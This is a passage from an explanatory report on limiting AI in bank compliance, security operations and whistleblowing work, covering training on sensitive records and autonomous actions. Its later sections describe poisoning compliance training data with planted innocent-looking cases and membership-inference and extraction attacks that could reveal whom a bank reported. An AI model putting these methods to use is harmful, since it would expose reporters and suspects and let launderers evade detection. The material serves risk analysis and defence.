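# Limits on AI in compliance and security work: training on sensitive records and acting without human approval

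## What do compliance and security teams use AI for, and what would be limited?

Banks and other large organisations employ people to look for wrongdoing by outsiders and by their own staff. The compliance team checks that the organisation obeys the law and its own rules, which in a bank includes looking for money laundering, fraud and sanctions breaches. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of the work in both teams starts with an alert, an automated signal that a transaction, person or device needs examination.

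Software has raised alerts for decades, mostly through rules that people write, such as one that flags every transfer to a certain country. Statistical models instead learn from past examples to score how unusual or risky an event is. Large language models, which analyse and produce text, now help with the reading and writing that follows an alert. Most recently, some organisations have added AI agents, which use a language model to plan steps and carry them out through software tools, for example by querying a database or locking an account.

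Two limits on this AI are in dispute. One concerns whether a model may learn from the sensitive records these teams hold, such as customers' payments, reports of suspected crime and the names of whistleblowers. The other concerns whether a system may stop a payment, close a case or cut off a computer without a person's approval. An organisation can adopt either limit without the other. For example, a bank might train a fraud model on ten years of customer data but have a person decide every case, or it might let an agent block payments even though its model has never learned from customer records.

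### A transaction alert at a bank

Suppose a café owner pays cash into her account eleven times in nine days, each time slightly less than the amount at which the bank must report a cash deposit. A rule matches the pattern and raises an alert. An analyst compares the deposits with the bank's customer due diligence, its check of who the customer is and how risky the relationship is. A café takes a lot of cash, so the analyst may close the alert with a written reason. If the deposits look too large for the business, the alert goes to an investigator, who traces where the money went next and writes up the case.

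A senior compliance officer then decides whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report of suspected crime that is called a suspicious transaction report in EU law. The café owner must not learn that they are under suspicion. Revealing this is called tipping off, and even suddenly freezing their card can reveal it.

AI is now used at each of these steps. Banks use neural networks and random forests (which combine the results of many decision trees) to find unusual payments and hidden links between them, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities. Some medium and large institutions also use generative AI in investigations to combine information from several sources and draft the narrative.

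The same draft describes an agent at a large international bank that already monitored more than 80 million signals a day. The agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. It has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. According to the draft, the agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. This is a before-and-after comparison at one bank, so it cannot separate the agent's effect from the effects of other defences or a change in how much fraud criminals attempted.

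Adoption figures depend heavily on who is surveyed. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms along with AI vendors and regulators. Of the firms, 57% were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 52% for money-laundering and identity checks. Adoption was lower in an early 2025 survey of 850 members of ACAMS, a professional body for anti-money-laundering specialists. The survey was run by SAS, a software company that sells tools of this kind. According to Business Forum's *SAS study* (2025), 18% had AI or machine learning in production and another 18% were testing it.

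Even combined, production and testing total 36%, well below the Cambridge figure. A year of growth may explain part of the gap, as may the Cambridge sample, which had 203 young financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions. Generative AI was even rarer among the specialists. SAS reported that 10% were piloting it and 55% had no plans to adopt it.

### How often an alert is right

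A calculation shows why banks want better detectors. The numbers are illustrative, since no bank knows how many of its customers are criminals. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are criminals, and its detector catches 80% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Innocent customers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
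| All customers | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,790 alerts, 800, or about 7%, are correct. The other 9,990 are false positives, alerts about innocent customers. The detector wrongly flags only one innocent customer in a hundred, but there are 999 innocent customers for every criminal, so false positives far outnumber correct alerts.

Catching more criminals would barely raise the share of alerts that are right. A detector that caught all 1,000 would raise 10,990 alerts, of which 9% would be right. Flagging fewer innocent customers would help more. If the detector flagged 0.5% of them instead of 1%, about 14% of the alerts would be right. For half of the alerts to be right, it could flag only 800 innocent customers, or roughly 0.08%.

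The specialists in the SAS survey know this problem from their work. Banking Exchange reported that 38% of them named fewer false positives as an advantage of AI, while 34% named faster and better investigations. If the bank in the example let the detector freeze accounts without human approval, it would freeze those of 9,990 innocent people along with those of 800 criminals. If the bank wanted a more precise detector, the obvious training data would be the records of past investigations, which the other limit could put off-limits.

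### A security alert

Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) have to decide faster. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the work of a SOC into collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating the alerts that matter and responding to real threats. Suppose that at two in the morning an accountant's laptop starts copying files from a server it has never contacted before, and security software on the laptop raises an alert. Triage means deciding whether the accountant is working late or somebody has stolen her password.

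If the password is stolen, the SOC contains the attack by cutting the laptop off from the network and disabling the account. Both steps also stop the accountant from working, which matters a lot if the analyst is wrong about the theft. Staff then recover from the attack by rebuilding the laptop, restoring damaged files and checking that the intruder has left nothing behind.

The main argument for AI is the volume of security alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the load at more than 3,000 alerts a day and says that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* describes a platform that combines signals from accounts, devices, networks and cloud services, suppresses false positives and ranks the remaining alerts for an analyst. The Centre suggests that AI could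 run several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) at once during an attack, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. It wants human approval of destructive or irreversible changes during recovery, such as rolling back data.

Analysts have adopted AI faster than their employers have organised its use. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS, found that 79% use AI or machine learning, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. An organisation that has not decided how its analysts use AI will struggle to know which records they feed into it, which matters for the limit on learning. In a separate SANS survey of security teams, the most commonly named barrier to integrating AI was trust in its decisions, cited by 40%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap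 as Use by Security Teams Surges* (2026).

### A report about a colleague

Misconduct cases often begin with a report from a person instead of an alert from a detector. Suppose an employee in purchasing uses the company's whistleblowing line to report that her manager steers contracts to a relative's firm. An intake officer judges how urgent and credible the report is, and limits who knows about it because the manager could retaliate. An investigator collects invoices, emails and door or login records, interviews witnesses and puts the allegation to the manager. Somebody outside the manager's chain of command then decides whether to discipline the manager, refer the case to the police or close it.

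Cases like this are few and vary widely, so an employer has little data to train its own statistical model. Language models fit the work better. They can translate or summarise a report, or find the forty relevant emails among forty thousand. Detectors are used where staff activity leaves regular records. The Financial Stability Board notes that financial institutions use AI to watch for unusual employee access and data transfers. Large exchanges use it to look for market abuse. The SOC can also become involved. Some of Crowley's respondents list a warning from human resources that somebody is losing their job as a trigger for a response.

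Adoption of AI for internal investigations and whistleblowing is hard to gauge because the Cambridge survey has no category for either. The closest category, HR and workforce management, had 34% of firms at the pilot stage, but it also covers work that has little to do with misconduct. Among regulators, 31% were piloting or using AI for market surveillance and misconduct detection, but they use it on the firms they supervise, not on their own staff.

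### What a limit on learning would cover

People often use "learns from data" to mean several things, only some of which change the AI model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific set of data, such as a bank's past SAR narratives. Both change the parameters, so a trace of a record may remain in the model after the bank deletes the record.

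Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When an investigator asks whether the café owner has appeared in earlier cases, software searches the case files and copies the relevant passages into the model's input, and the model answers from them. A prompt, the text that a user types or pastes in, does not change the parameters either.

A sensitive record may be kept even if no model is trained on it. Many organisations, and many of their vendors, log prompts and answers to trace faults or abuse. Logging doesn't change the model, but it creates another copy of the record, which could later be used for training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model together with tools, external data sources, memory and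 planning workflows. An agent could therefore also store a fact such as "this customer was the subject of a report" in its memory without any training.

A ban on training with sensitive records would most affect statistical fraud detectors, because a bank usually builds them from its own past transactions. It would barely affect a purchased language model that reads case files through retrieval. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms run internal workflows on external models of this general kind. In SOCs, 38% of Crowley's respondents use vendors' AI products unmodified, and 31% customise them, which may involve fine-tuning or only a change of settings. Another 20% build their own.

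A firm that buys an AI product may not know whether it learns from the firm's data. The Financial Stability Board reports that banks often have limited visibility into how a vendor uses their data. Detection rules are also an awkward case, because the fraud agent described earlier writes them from patterns in customers' transactions. Information from those records then shapes later decisions even if nobody has trained a model on them.

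### What a limit on acting would cover

Grouping AI actions by the person's role in them is useful. The levels below run from least to most autonomy, with an invented example from each kind of work.

| Level | Bank alert | Security alert | Staff case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting: a person decides and carries out the step | Drafts a SAR narrative for an investigator | Recommends isolating a laptop | Lists emails that may bear on the allegation |
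| Acting after approval | Submits the SAR once the officer agrees | Isolates the laptop once an analyst agrees | Preserves a mailbox once the investigator agrees |
| Acting with later review | Holds a payment, which an analyst checks the same day | Disables an account, which an analyst can restore | Assigns new reports to teams, and an officer checks the assignments weekly |
| Acting alone | Closes low-scoring alerts that nobody reads | Blocks suspicious web addresses with no check | Discards reports that it classes as spam |

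If a person must approve a particular action before it takes effect, the bottom two rows are ruled out for that action. The Financial Stability Board uses its own terms for similar distinctions. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves every decision the AI makes, "human-on-the-loop" means that a person steps in periodically or only where necessary, and "human-in-command" means that people set the boundaries and the degree of autonomy without approving each step. Any of these can be combined with a kill switch that lets staff halt the system.

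The same product can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. The SOC platform only makes a suggestion when it ranks incidents for an analyst, but when it suppresses an alert as a false positive, it acts, and probably alone, since the analyst never sees the alert. Closing the café owner's alert is as much a decision as reporting her. A policy that lists only dramatic steps, such as freezing an account, can easily leave out decisions to take no further action.

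Financial firms surveyed in the UK mostly use AI agents to recommend actions, which people then decide on and carry out. The Bank of England ran the survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, and published it in October. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

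Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30% of respondents were using agents and 25% were piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查：30%機構已採用 95%料加快應用*, a news report in Chinese. The regulator asked for controls in proportion to what an application is allowed to do and the harm it could cause, but did not require a person to approve every action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from security agencies, is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would keep agents out of nearly every step of the three cases above, including those where they only make suggestions, because the records are sensitive.

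## What does a model gain from past compliance records, and what errors does it inherit?

A statistical model learns to recognise money laundering by comparing confirmed cases with ordinary activity. Banks have plenty of records of ordinary activity but very few confirmed cases, so they want to train on every case they have. Those records also contain the mistakes of the people who made them, which the model can repeat.

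### Why firms want to train on real cases

If a bank with a million customers has confirmed 60 launderers in five years, and they used ten different methods, a model trained on its records has about six examples of each. An expert can write a rule for a method the bank has never seen, but only after thinking of it, and criminals change their methods once banks detect them.

Each bank also sees only part of a criminal network. The café owner's bank would see her cash deposits and the transfers that follow, but not that the account receiving her transfers, at a different bank, also collects money from thirty other cafés.

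The industry's answer is to pool records. Petrasic, Saltzman and colleagues (2019), in *AML Information Sharing in a Technology-Enabled and Privacy-Conscious World*, a paper from the law firm White & Case, described the case for letting banks share "pre-suspicion" records, which cover accounts and transactions that have not yet raised suspicion. A model could learn from more varied examples, and compliance officers at several banks could check its results, which should reduce false positives. The drawback is for ordinary customers, whose payments would enter the shared pool although nobody suspects them of anything.

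Five years later, the U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) similarly found that firms do not share enough fraud data with each other to train anti-fraud models. The report draws on 42 interviews with banks, vendors and trade bodies in late 2023. One large firm estimated that models trained entirely on its own history had cut fraud by 50%, though other defences may have contributed. Small banks have too few past cases to do the same, and Treasury expected criminals blocked at large banks to move to small ones. Small banks can buy a vendor's model, but they then have less control over how it is built and tested.

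Security teams have less of a shortage of shared data. Financial firms have exchanged information on cyberthreats through a dedicated centre since 1999, and more of them now give vendors anonymised data to improve intrusion detection for all the vendors' customers. Firms probably share this data more readily partly because an attacker's internet address reveals little about a firm's customers, while a fraud record is usually about a particular customer.

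### What has changed since 2024

Banks began to close the gap in sharing fraud data themselves. American Banker's *Treasury accuses banks of 'insufficient data sharing' on fraud* reported that the American Bankers Association planned an exchange through which a bank could warn others about a fraudster's account in time to stop a payment.

The larger change came in June 2026 from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives SARs. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from lawsuits when they exchange information about suspected money laundering, but many banks doubted that it covered fraud. Treasury announced that it does. Banks may share personal details and alerts from their monitoring systems, in real time and in any format, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Clarifies The Scope Of Section 314(b) Information Sharing Includes Fraud*. Two bank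 regulators then encouraged banks to take part, according to American Banker's *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud*. Pape (2026), in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*, reports that by FinCEN's count, most of the information banks share under the programme already concerns fraud.

FinCEN reads the law as letting banks share fraud data in real time, which helps a bank stop a particular payment more than it helps a bank train a model. Banks still may not share a suspicious activity report (SAR) or reveal that one exists, and they may use what they receive only against money laundering and the fraud behind it. A former bank regulator also pointed out that no court has tested FinCEN's reading, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (2026). The legal protection for sharing covers suspected activity, so a pool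 of shared data would contain what some bank had already noticed. It would lack the pre-suspicion records that the industry wanted and the crimes that every bank missed.

### What Project Hertha measured

There are few good measurements of what a model gains from such data. The U.S. Treasury credits a fraud-detection effort that included machine learning with recovering $1 billion in fraudulent and improper payments (*Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, 2024). The figure does not show how much older methods would have recovered.

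*Project Hertha*, run by the Bank for International Settlements' technology arm, the BIS Innovation Hub, with the Bank of England, used a controlled comparison to test whether the operator of a payment system, who sees transfers between all banks, could help each bank find criminal accounts. The researchers simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and 308 million transactions. They included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, so that 1% of accounts were criminal.

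The researchers trained the models on the first nine months of data, with labelled examples of seven types of scheme, and tested them on the last three months. They left the other three types out of training to see how well the models detected unfamiliar methods. Banks had full data on their own customers. The operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a pseudonym for each side. Every model flagged 1% of accounts, so a model that found more criminals also raised fewer false positives.

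| Criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment operator alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Types withheld from training | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

In the project, banks found 12% more criminal accounts with the operator's help, a rise of five percentage points. The gain was largest for schemes that ran through many accounts at many banks, and much smaller for schemes that used few accounts and mixed cash with other payments. Banks did best when they fed the operator's scores into their own models and used past investigations to learn when to rely on them. A bank that relied only on the operator's scores would have done worse than with its own.

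Labels made a much bigger difference than the operator's help. The operator's model found 39% of criminal accounts when it was given examples of confirmed cases. A model that had no such examples and looked only for unusual activity found 6%, and between 92% and 95% of the accounts it flagged were innocent. The labels helped even with withheld types of scheme, where the first model found 31% and the second found 5%.

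The operator's model did reasonably well without names or addresses, so a rule that strips them from training data might reduce performance only slightly. But the model needed labels showing which accounts had turned out to be criminal. In a real bank, that information is in suspicious activity reports (SARs) and case files, which are among its most confidential records. The BIS Innovation Hub lists past SARs as one possible source of labels, and notes that the banks' feedback to the operator would have to avoid tipping off the people under investigation.

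Hertha's labels were also perfect. The researchers had created every criminal account, so they knew where all of them were.

### What a filed report teaches

When the café owner's bank files a SAR, it records that an analyst could not explain her deposits and that a senior officer agreed. Nobody has established that she committed a crime. If the bank then trains a model by labeling every customer with a SAR as a criminal, the model learns which customers the bank's staff tend to report.

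A model trained on past compliance decisions might help new analysts follow the practice of experienced ones, or put the most pressing alerts at the top of the queue. But if the bank tests the model against those same decisions, a model that reproduced all of them would score 100% while repeating every mistake behind them. For example, if analysts used to report florists every February because they did not know that Valentine's Day raises sales, the model would report them too.

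Banks could correct their labels if they learned what became of their reports, but they seldom find out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* that FinCEN and law enforcement gave firms some feedback on whether their reports were useful, but not regularly or broadly. A later GAO report with the same main title, *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), explained that this is partly because law enforcement agencies usually do not track which reports helped them, so FinCEN has little to pass on.

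Fraud cases provide better training labels than money laundering cases because fraud has victims who may complain, though many never do. According to American Banker, Americans reported losing about $12 billion to fraud in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission estimated that the true figure could have reached $195.9 billion. If losses were that high, victims reported only about 6% of them. A model trained on complaints would be best at spotting the kinds of fraud that people are willing to report.

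A firm can reduce the problem by recording each type of outcome separately. An alert that an analyst closed in two minutes is weaker evidence of innocence than one that an investigator cleared after a month, and a SAR is weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction. The BIS Innovation Hub cites earlier research in which distinguishing between outcomes improved the detection of money laundering.

Staff cases have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Suppose a company has rarely upheld complaints against senior managers because its investigators used to answer to those managers. A model trained on its case files would rate new complaints against senior managers as weak. The purchasing employee's report about her manager would start with a low score because of how the company had treated other people's reports.

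### The cases that nobody investigated

A bank learns the outcome only of cases that somebody chose to examine. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The bank in the earlier calculation could learn something about each of the 10,790 customers it flagged, but it learned nothing about the other 989,210, of whom 200 were criminals. If the training data labels all the unflagged customers innocent, 200 of those labels are wrong. These are the criminals the detector missed, so retraining on these records teaches it to keep missing them.

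The real gap is probably much larger than 200 in 1,000. The Hertha researchers cite an estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that countries recover less than 2% of illicit money. Security teams have a similar gap. Fuchs estimates that in many organisations, nearly half of the SOC's alerts go uninvestigated. If the ticketing system closes those alerts automatically after thirty days, a model trained on the tickets may treat them as false positives.

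The problem gets worse when the model decides where investigators look next. Suppose a bank has 20,000 customers, half of whom send money abroad. Launderers are equally common in both halves. The bank can carry out 1,000 investigations a year, and an old rule assigns 800 of them to customers who send money abroad. Within each half, investigators choose customers at random and always recognise a launderer when they investigate one.

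| | Send money abroad | Do not send money abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Launderers | 500 | 500 |
| Customers investigated | 800 | 200 |
| Launderers found | 40 | 10 |
| Found, as a share of all customers | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Found, as a share of those investigated | 5% | 5% |

A model that treats uninvestigated customers as innocent will rate people who send money abroad as four times riskier than other customers. If the bank divides next year's investigations in that ratio, it will again investigate 800 customers who send money abroad and 200 who don't. Assuming that new launderers replace the ones it caught, it will again find 40 in the first group and 10 in the second. This appears to confirm the model's prediction, but the bank has only repeated its old rule.

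The bank might instead send all 1,000 investigations to the group with the higher score. It would then find 50 launderers there, investigate 950 innocent people, and find nobody in the other group. The next model would learn from records that show no laundering by customers who do not send money abroad. The error can also hide a real difference. If launderers were twice as common among customers who do not send money abroad, the first 200 investigations of that group would find 20 launderers, and the model would still rate the group as half as risky as the other.

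The last row of the table avoids this problem by counting only the customers whom the bank investigated. This works here because investigators chose people at random within each group. Real investigators choose the most suspicious cases, so a bank would have to investigate some unflagged customers at random to get a fair comparison. That is expensive, because the bank in the earlier calculation would need to investigate about 5,000 unflagged people to find one criminal. Sampling customers just below the alert threshold would be cheaper, but the bank would learn little about criminals with very low scores.

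People who send money abroad are often migrants, so a loop of this kind can turn an old rule into a lasting burden on one community. Industry representatives told Treasury that historical data could overrepresent certain demographic groups in fraud cases. This problem is harder to detect if the model closes low-scoring alerts without human approval, because the bank loses the labels an analyst would have added and the model's own decisions become the evidence that those customers were innocent.

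### Planted records

Criminals can also put errors into the records on purpose. In data poisoning, someone corrupts a model's training data, or the model itself, to make the model less accurate or make it produce a result they want. An insider with access to the case system might change labels directly. An outsider may not need to break in, because much of the training data comes from customers' own behaviour.

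Suppose a bank has 40 past alerts about a certain pattern of cash deposits, and 20 of them turned out to be laundering. A model trained on them would put the risk at about 50%. A launderer now arranges for 60 honest-looking businesses to make similar deposits, each with genuine receipts, and the analysts correctly clear all 60. The records now show laundering in only 20 of 100 such cases, so the retrained model puts the risk at about 20%. If the bank raises an alert only above 30%, the launderer can then use the pattern to launder money without raising one. The 60 planted records are among a million, too few to change the model's overall accuracy, so an ordinary test would not reveal them.

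The example works because confirmed cases are rare. Pooling data eases that shortage, but records planted at one careless bank could then reach the models of every bank in the pool.

Evidence of how often criminals plant cases in compliance records is weak. Most of the financial firms that spoke to the U.S. Treasury in late 2023 said that most successful real-world attacks had relied on tricking or impersonating people, and only a few firms had begun to examine attacks specific to AI. Those interviews are now almost three years old. A successful planted case would also look like any other alert that an analyst had correctly closed, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

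### Whether synthetic data avoids these faults

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. The people who generate it decide which accounts are criminal, so every account has a known label without SARs or investigations. Small banks with almost no cases of their own can also use it.

To build the synthetic Hertha data, the BIS Innovation Hub trained generative models on real customers' anonymised bank transactions, created artificial customers to match British economic statistics, and simulated their payments. It then adjusted the simulation until the results were similar to real payment statistics. The final data contains no real customers, but a strict ban on training with customer records would still rule out this kind of synthetic data unless it made an exception for anonymised data.

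The source data did not show criminal networks, so the team designed the crimes from published reports, academic work and expert advice. A model trained on the result learns laundering as experts understand it, and experts know most about the schemes that investigators have uncovered. The bias from selective labels can therefore return through the experts' knowledge, even though every account in the data has a correct label. The data also leaves out business accounts, so it has no equivalent of the café owner.

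Matching real payment statistics shows that the ordinary payments are realistic, but it is much weaker evidence that the simulated crimes are. A stronger test would train one model on synthetic records and another on real ones, then run both on real cases with known outcomes. Hertha did not run this test. Its team generated the data because they had no equivalent real source, and they expect the findings to carry over to real payments but have not measured whether they do. The 39% and 49% results measure how well models found schemes that the researchers had designed. For comparison, Hertha's report cites claims that as many as 95% of alerts in many banks' systems are false positives.

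The data is better suited to comparing detection methods, because each can be tested on the same simulated crimes. A bank could also use synthetic variations to turn its six examples of a laundering method into several hundred, which may help a model recognise small changes in that method. The variations would not include a method that nobody has yet discovered. The bank would still need its own confirmed cases to check whether the model's alerts were right.

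## How can a trained model reveal the records it learned from?

Training leaves traces of individual records in a model. Software shows the model a record, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts that record slightly better. Most of these adjustments combine to capture general patterns, such as the way launderers split cash deposits. Others mainly improve the model's prediction of a single record, which researchers call memorisation.

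Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model on its past SAR narratives to draft new ones. One narrative names a wholesaler, Marlowe Tiles, as the company that received the café owner's transfers. Before fine-tuning, the model might have assigned that name a probability of one in ten million after the words "transferred the money to". Afterwards, the probability might be one in ten thousand. The model would still almost never write the name, but anyone who could compare the two probabilities would suspect that the name was in the training data.

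### Reproducing a record and recognising one

Extraction means getting a model to output a record from its training data. Someone who already has a record can use membership inference to work out from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. The narrative about Marlowe Tiles would be hard to extract, but someone who already had it might easily find out whether the model was trained on it.

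According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), early research showed that outsiders could extract hundreds of training passages word for word from language models, including rare and sensitive ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the first halves of 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in its training data. With the best settings, the model completed about half of them exactly. The passages came from a public contest in extracting training data, so they are a poor guide to training text in general. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites some estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model and on how researchers prompt it.

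A test can also identify a record as training data even when the record is very hard to extract from the model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on web text to compare models that had read a given text with models that had not. Of the 1,000 texts that their test most confidently marked as training data for one model, 713 were training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

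Filtering customers' names out of the answers of a bank's model would make extraction harder but might do nothing to prevent membership inference. That attack relies on the probability the model assigns to a text, so the name never has to appear in an answer.

### Repeated and unusual records

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measures how much easier repetition makes it to recognise a record. The researchers re-ran one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model with a billion parameters, and added one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin flip. The model's developer had already published a run on the same data without the added documents, so the researchers could see what each document changed.

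The test caught 6% of the scientific papers that appeared once in the training data, while wrongly flagging 1% of papers that were not in it. It caught 14% of papers that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. Each group of repeated papers had only about 100 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

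A bank may report the same customer every few months and copy most of the previous narrative each time. Deleting exact duplicates before training would leave these near-copies in the data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a language model trained on a slightly different version of a text has in effect been trained on the text itself.

Repetition matters less in some fine-tuned models. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports. How often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they could extract it. They suspect that the surrounding text and whether the name helps with the task matter more.

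Unusual content is the other risk factor. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), researchers removed all duplicates from the training data and found that the model memorised texts more strongly when they had more rare words. Of the twenty texts it memorised most, seventeen included other languages, such as Japanese or Hebrew.

*Memory Dial* (2026) also suggests that unusual records are more exposed to membership tests, which look for the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from memorisation. When the researchers strengthened memorisation, the predictions for rare sequences improved the most. They also found that models recall common sequences more easily than rare ones, but common text is easy to predict before any memorisation. SAR narratives are full of unusual content, including account numbers, company names and foreign surnames.

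### When membership alone reveals a report

Learning that a person's record was in the training data often reveals little. If a bank trains a fraud detector on all its customers, being in the training data shows only that the person is a customer. But the model that drafts SARs was trained only on customers the bank had reported, so anyone who learns that the café owner is in its training data also learns that the bank reported her, which the bank must not disclose.

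Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers and has reported 1,000 of them, so a randomly chosen customer has a 1% chance of being in the training data. A test detects 10% of the reported customers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported customers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Other customers | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
| All customers | 199 | 99,801 | 100,000 |

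The bank reported 100 of the 199 people who test positive, so a positive result raises the chance that someone was reported from 1% to about 50%, even though the test misses nine out of ten reported customers. This is because a reported customer is 100 times as likely to test positive as anybody else (10% versus 0.1%), which raises the odds from 1:99 to 100:99. A negative result barely changes the chance, since 0.9% of the people who test negative are in the data.

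A launderer would probably empty an account if he thought there was a 50% chance that the bank had reported him. The test also harms the 99 people it wrongly flags if a business partner or an employer sees the result.

Staff reports are more exposed because each suspect's starting probability is higher. Suppose an employer trains a model only on whistleblowing reports, and the purchasing manager already knows that one of five people reported her. Each starts with a 20% chance of being the reporter. A positive result for one of them on the same test would raise that person's chance to about 96%.

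These examples are harder to carry out than the arithmetic suggests, because the tester needs a record that closely resembles the one in the training data and usually also needs detailed output, such as the probability that the model gives to each word. A customer knows his own payments, so he could test a model that learned from reported customers' transactions, but he does not have the narrative that an analyst wrote about him. A bank also has no reason to show customers the detailed output. Employees, contractors and vendors are more likely to have both the record and the output.

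### Sceptics and large models that read their data once

Researchers have disputed since at least 2024 whether membership tests work on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two reasons for their poor results. A large model usually passes over a huge amount of text only once, so a single document may leave little trace. Documents inside and outside the training data also overlap so much that the distinction is blurred.

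The sceptics' other objection is that many apparent successes come from badly designed experiments. Researchers who don't control the training often treat older documents as the training data and newer ones as the comparison. A test can then succeed by detecting differences in topic or style, without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting classifier that had no access to the model but caught 94.7% of the supposed training texts in one such benchmark, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It beat the best published test on that benchmark. *SoK* (2024) reports the same flaw in every benchmark of this type that its team could obtain.

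Wang and colleagues then built a fairer comparison using Pythia, a family of open models. They took each model partway through training and compared text it had already read with text that came later in the same shuffled order. None of six published tests did significantly better than guessing at telling the two apart, on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The team could not run the strongest known test, which requires training many extra models for comparison.

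Hayes and colleagues tested whether they could tell which of two texts was in a model's training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and their test was right less than 70% of the time for every model trained for one pass on a typical amount of data. Ten passes over the data raised the test's score on one model from 57% to 80%.

Banaei and colleagues had a copy of the model that differed only in the added documents, an advantage no real attacker would have. Even so, they caught just 3.8% of documents that appeared once, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The rate varied widely by type of text. When they set a separate threshold for each type, they caught 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers. If short, formulaic text is generally easier to recognise, some compliance records may be closer to the posts than to the papers in how often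 they are caught.

A group of records is also much easier to recognise than one. By averaging their results over 20 documents, Banaei and colleagues could tell a group from the training data apart from a group outside it 99% of the time. A launderer who controls twenty accounts might use such a test to find out whether the bank has reported the network. He would need comparable accounts that he knew the bank had not reported, and few outsiders could be sure of any. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can tell how well a test works in practice without a proper sample of records from outside the training data. A bank employee with access to the case system would have that sample.

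### Fine-tuned language models

Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns models trained on web text in about one pass. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own cases uses far less text and often trains on it several times. Researchers can also decide in advance which records to leave out of training, which avoids the faulty comparisons.

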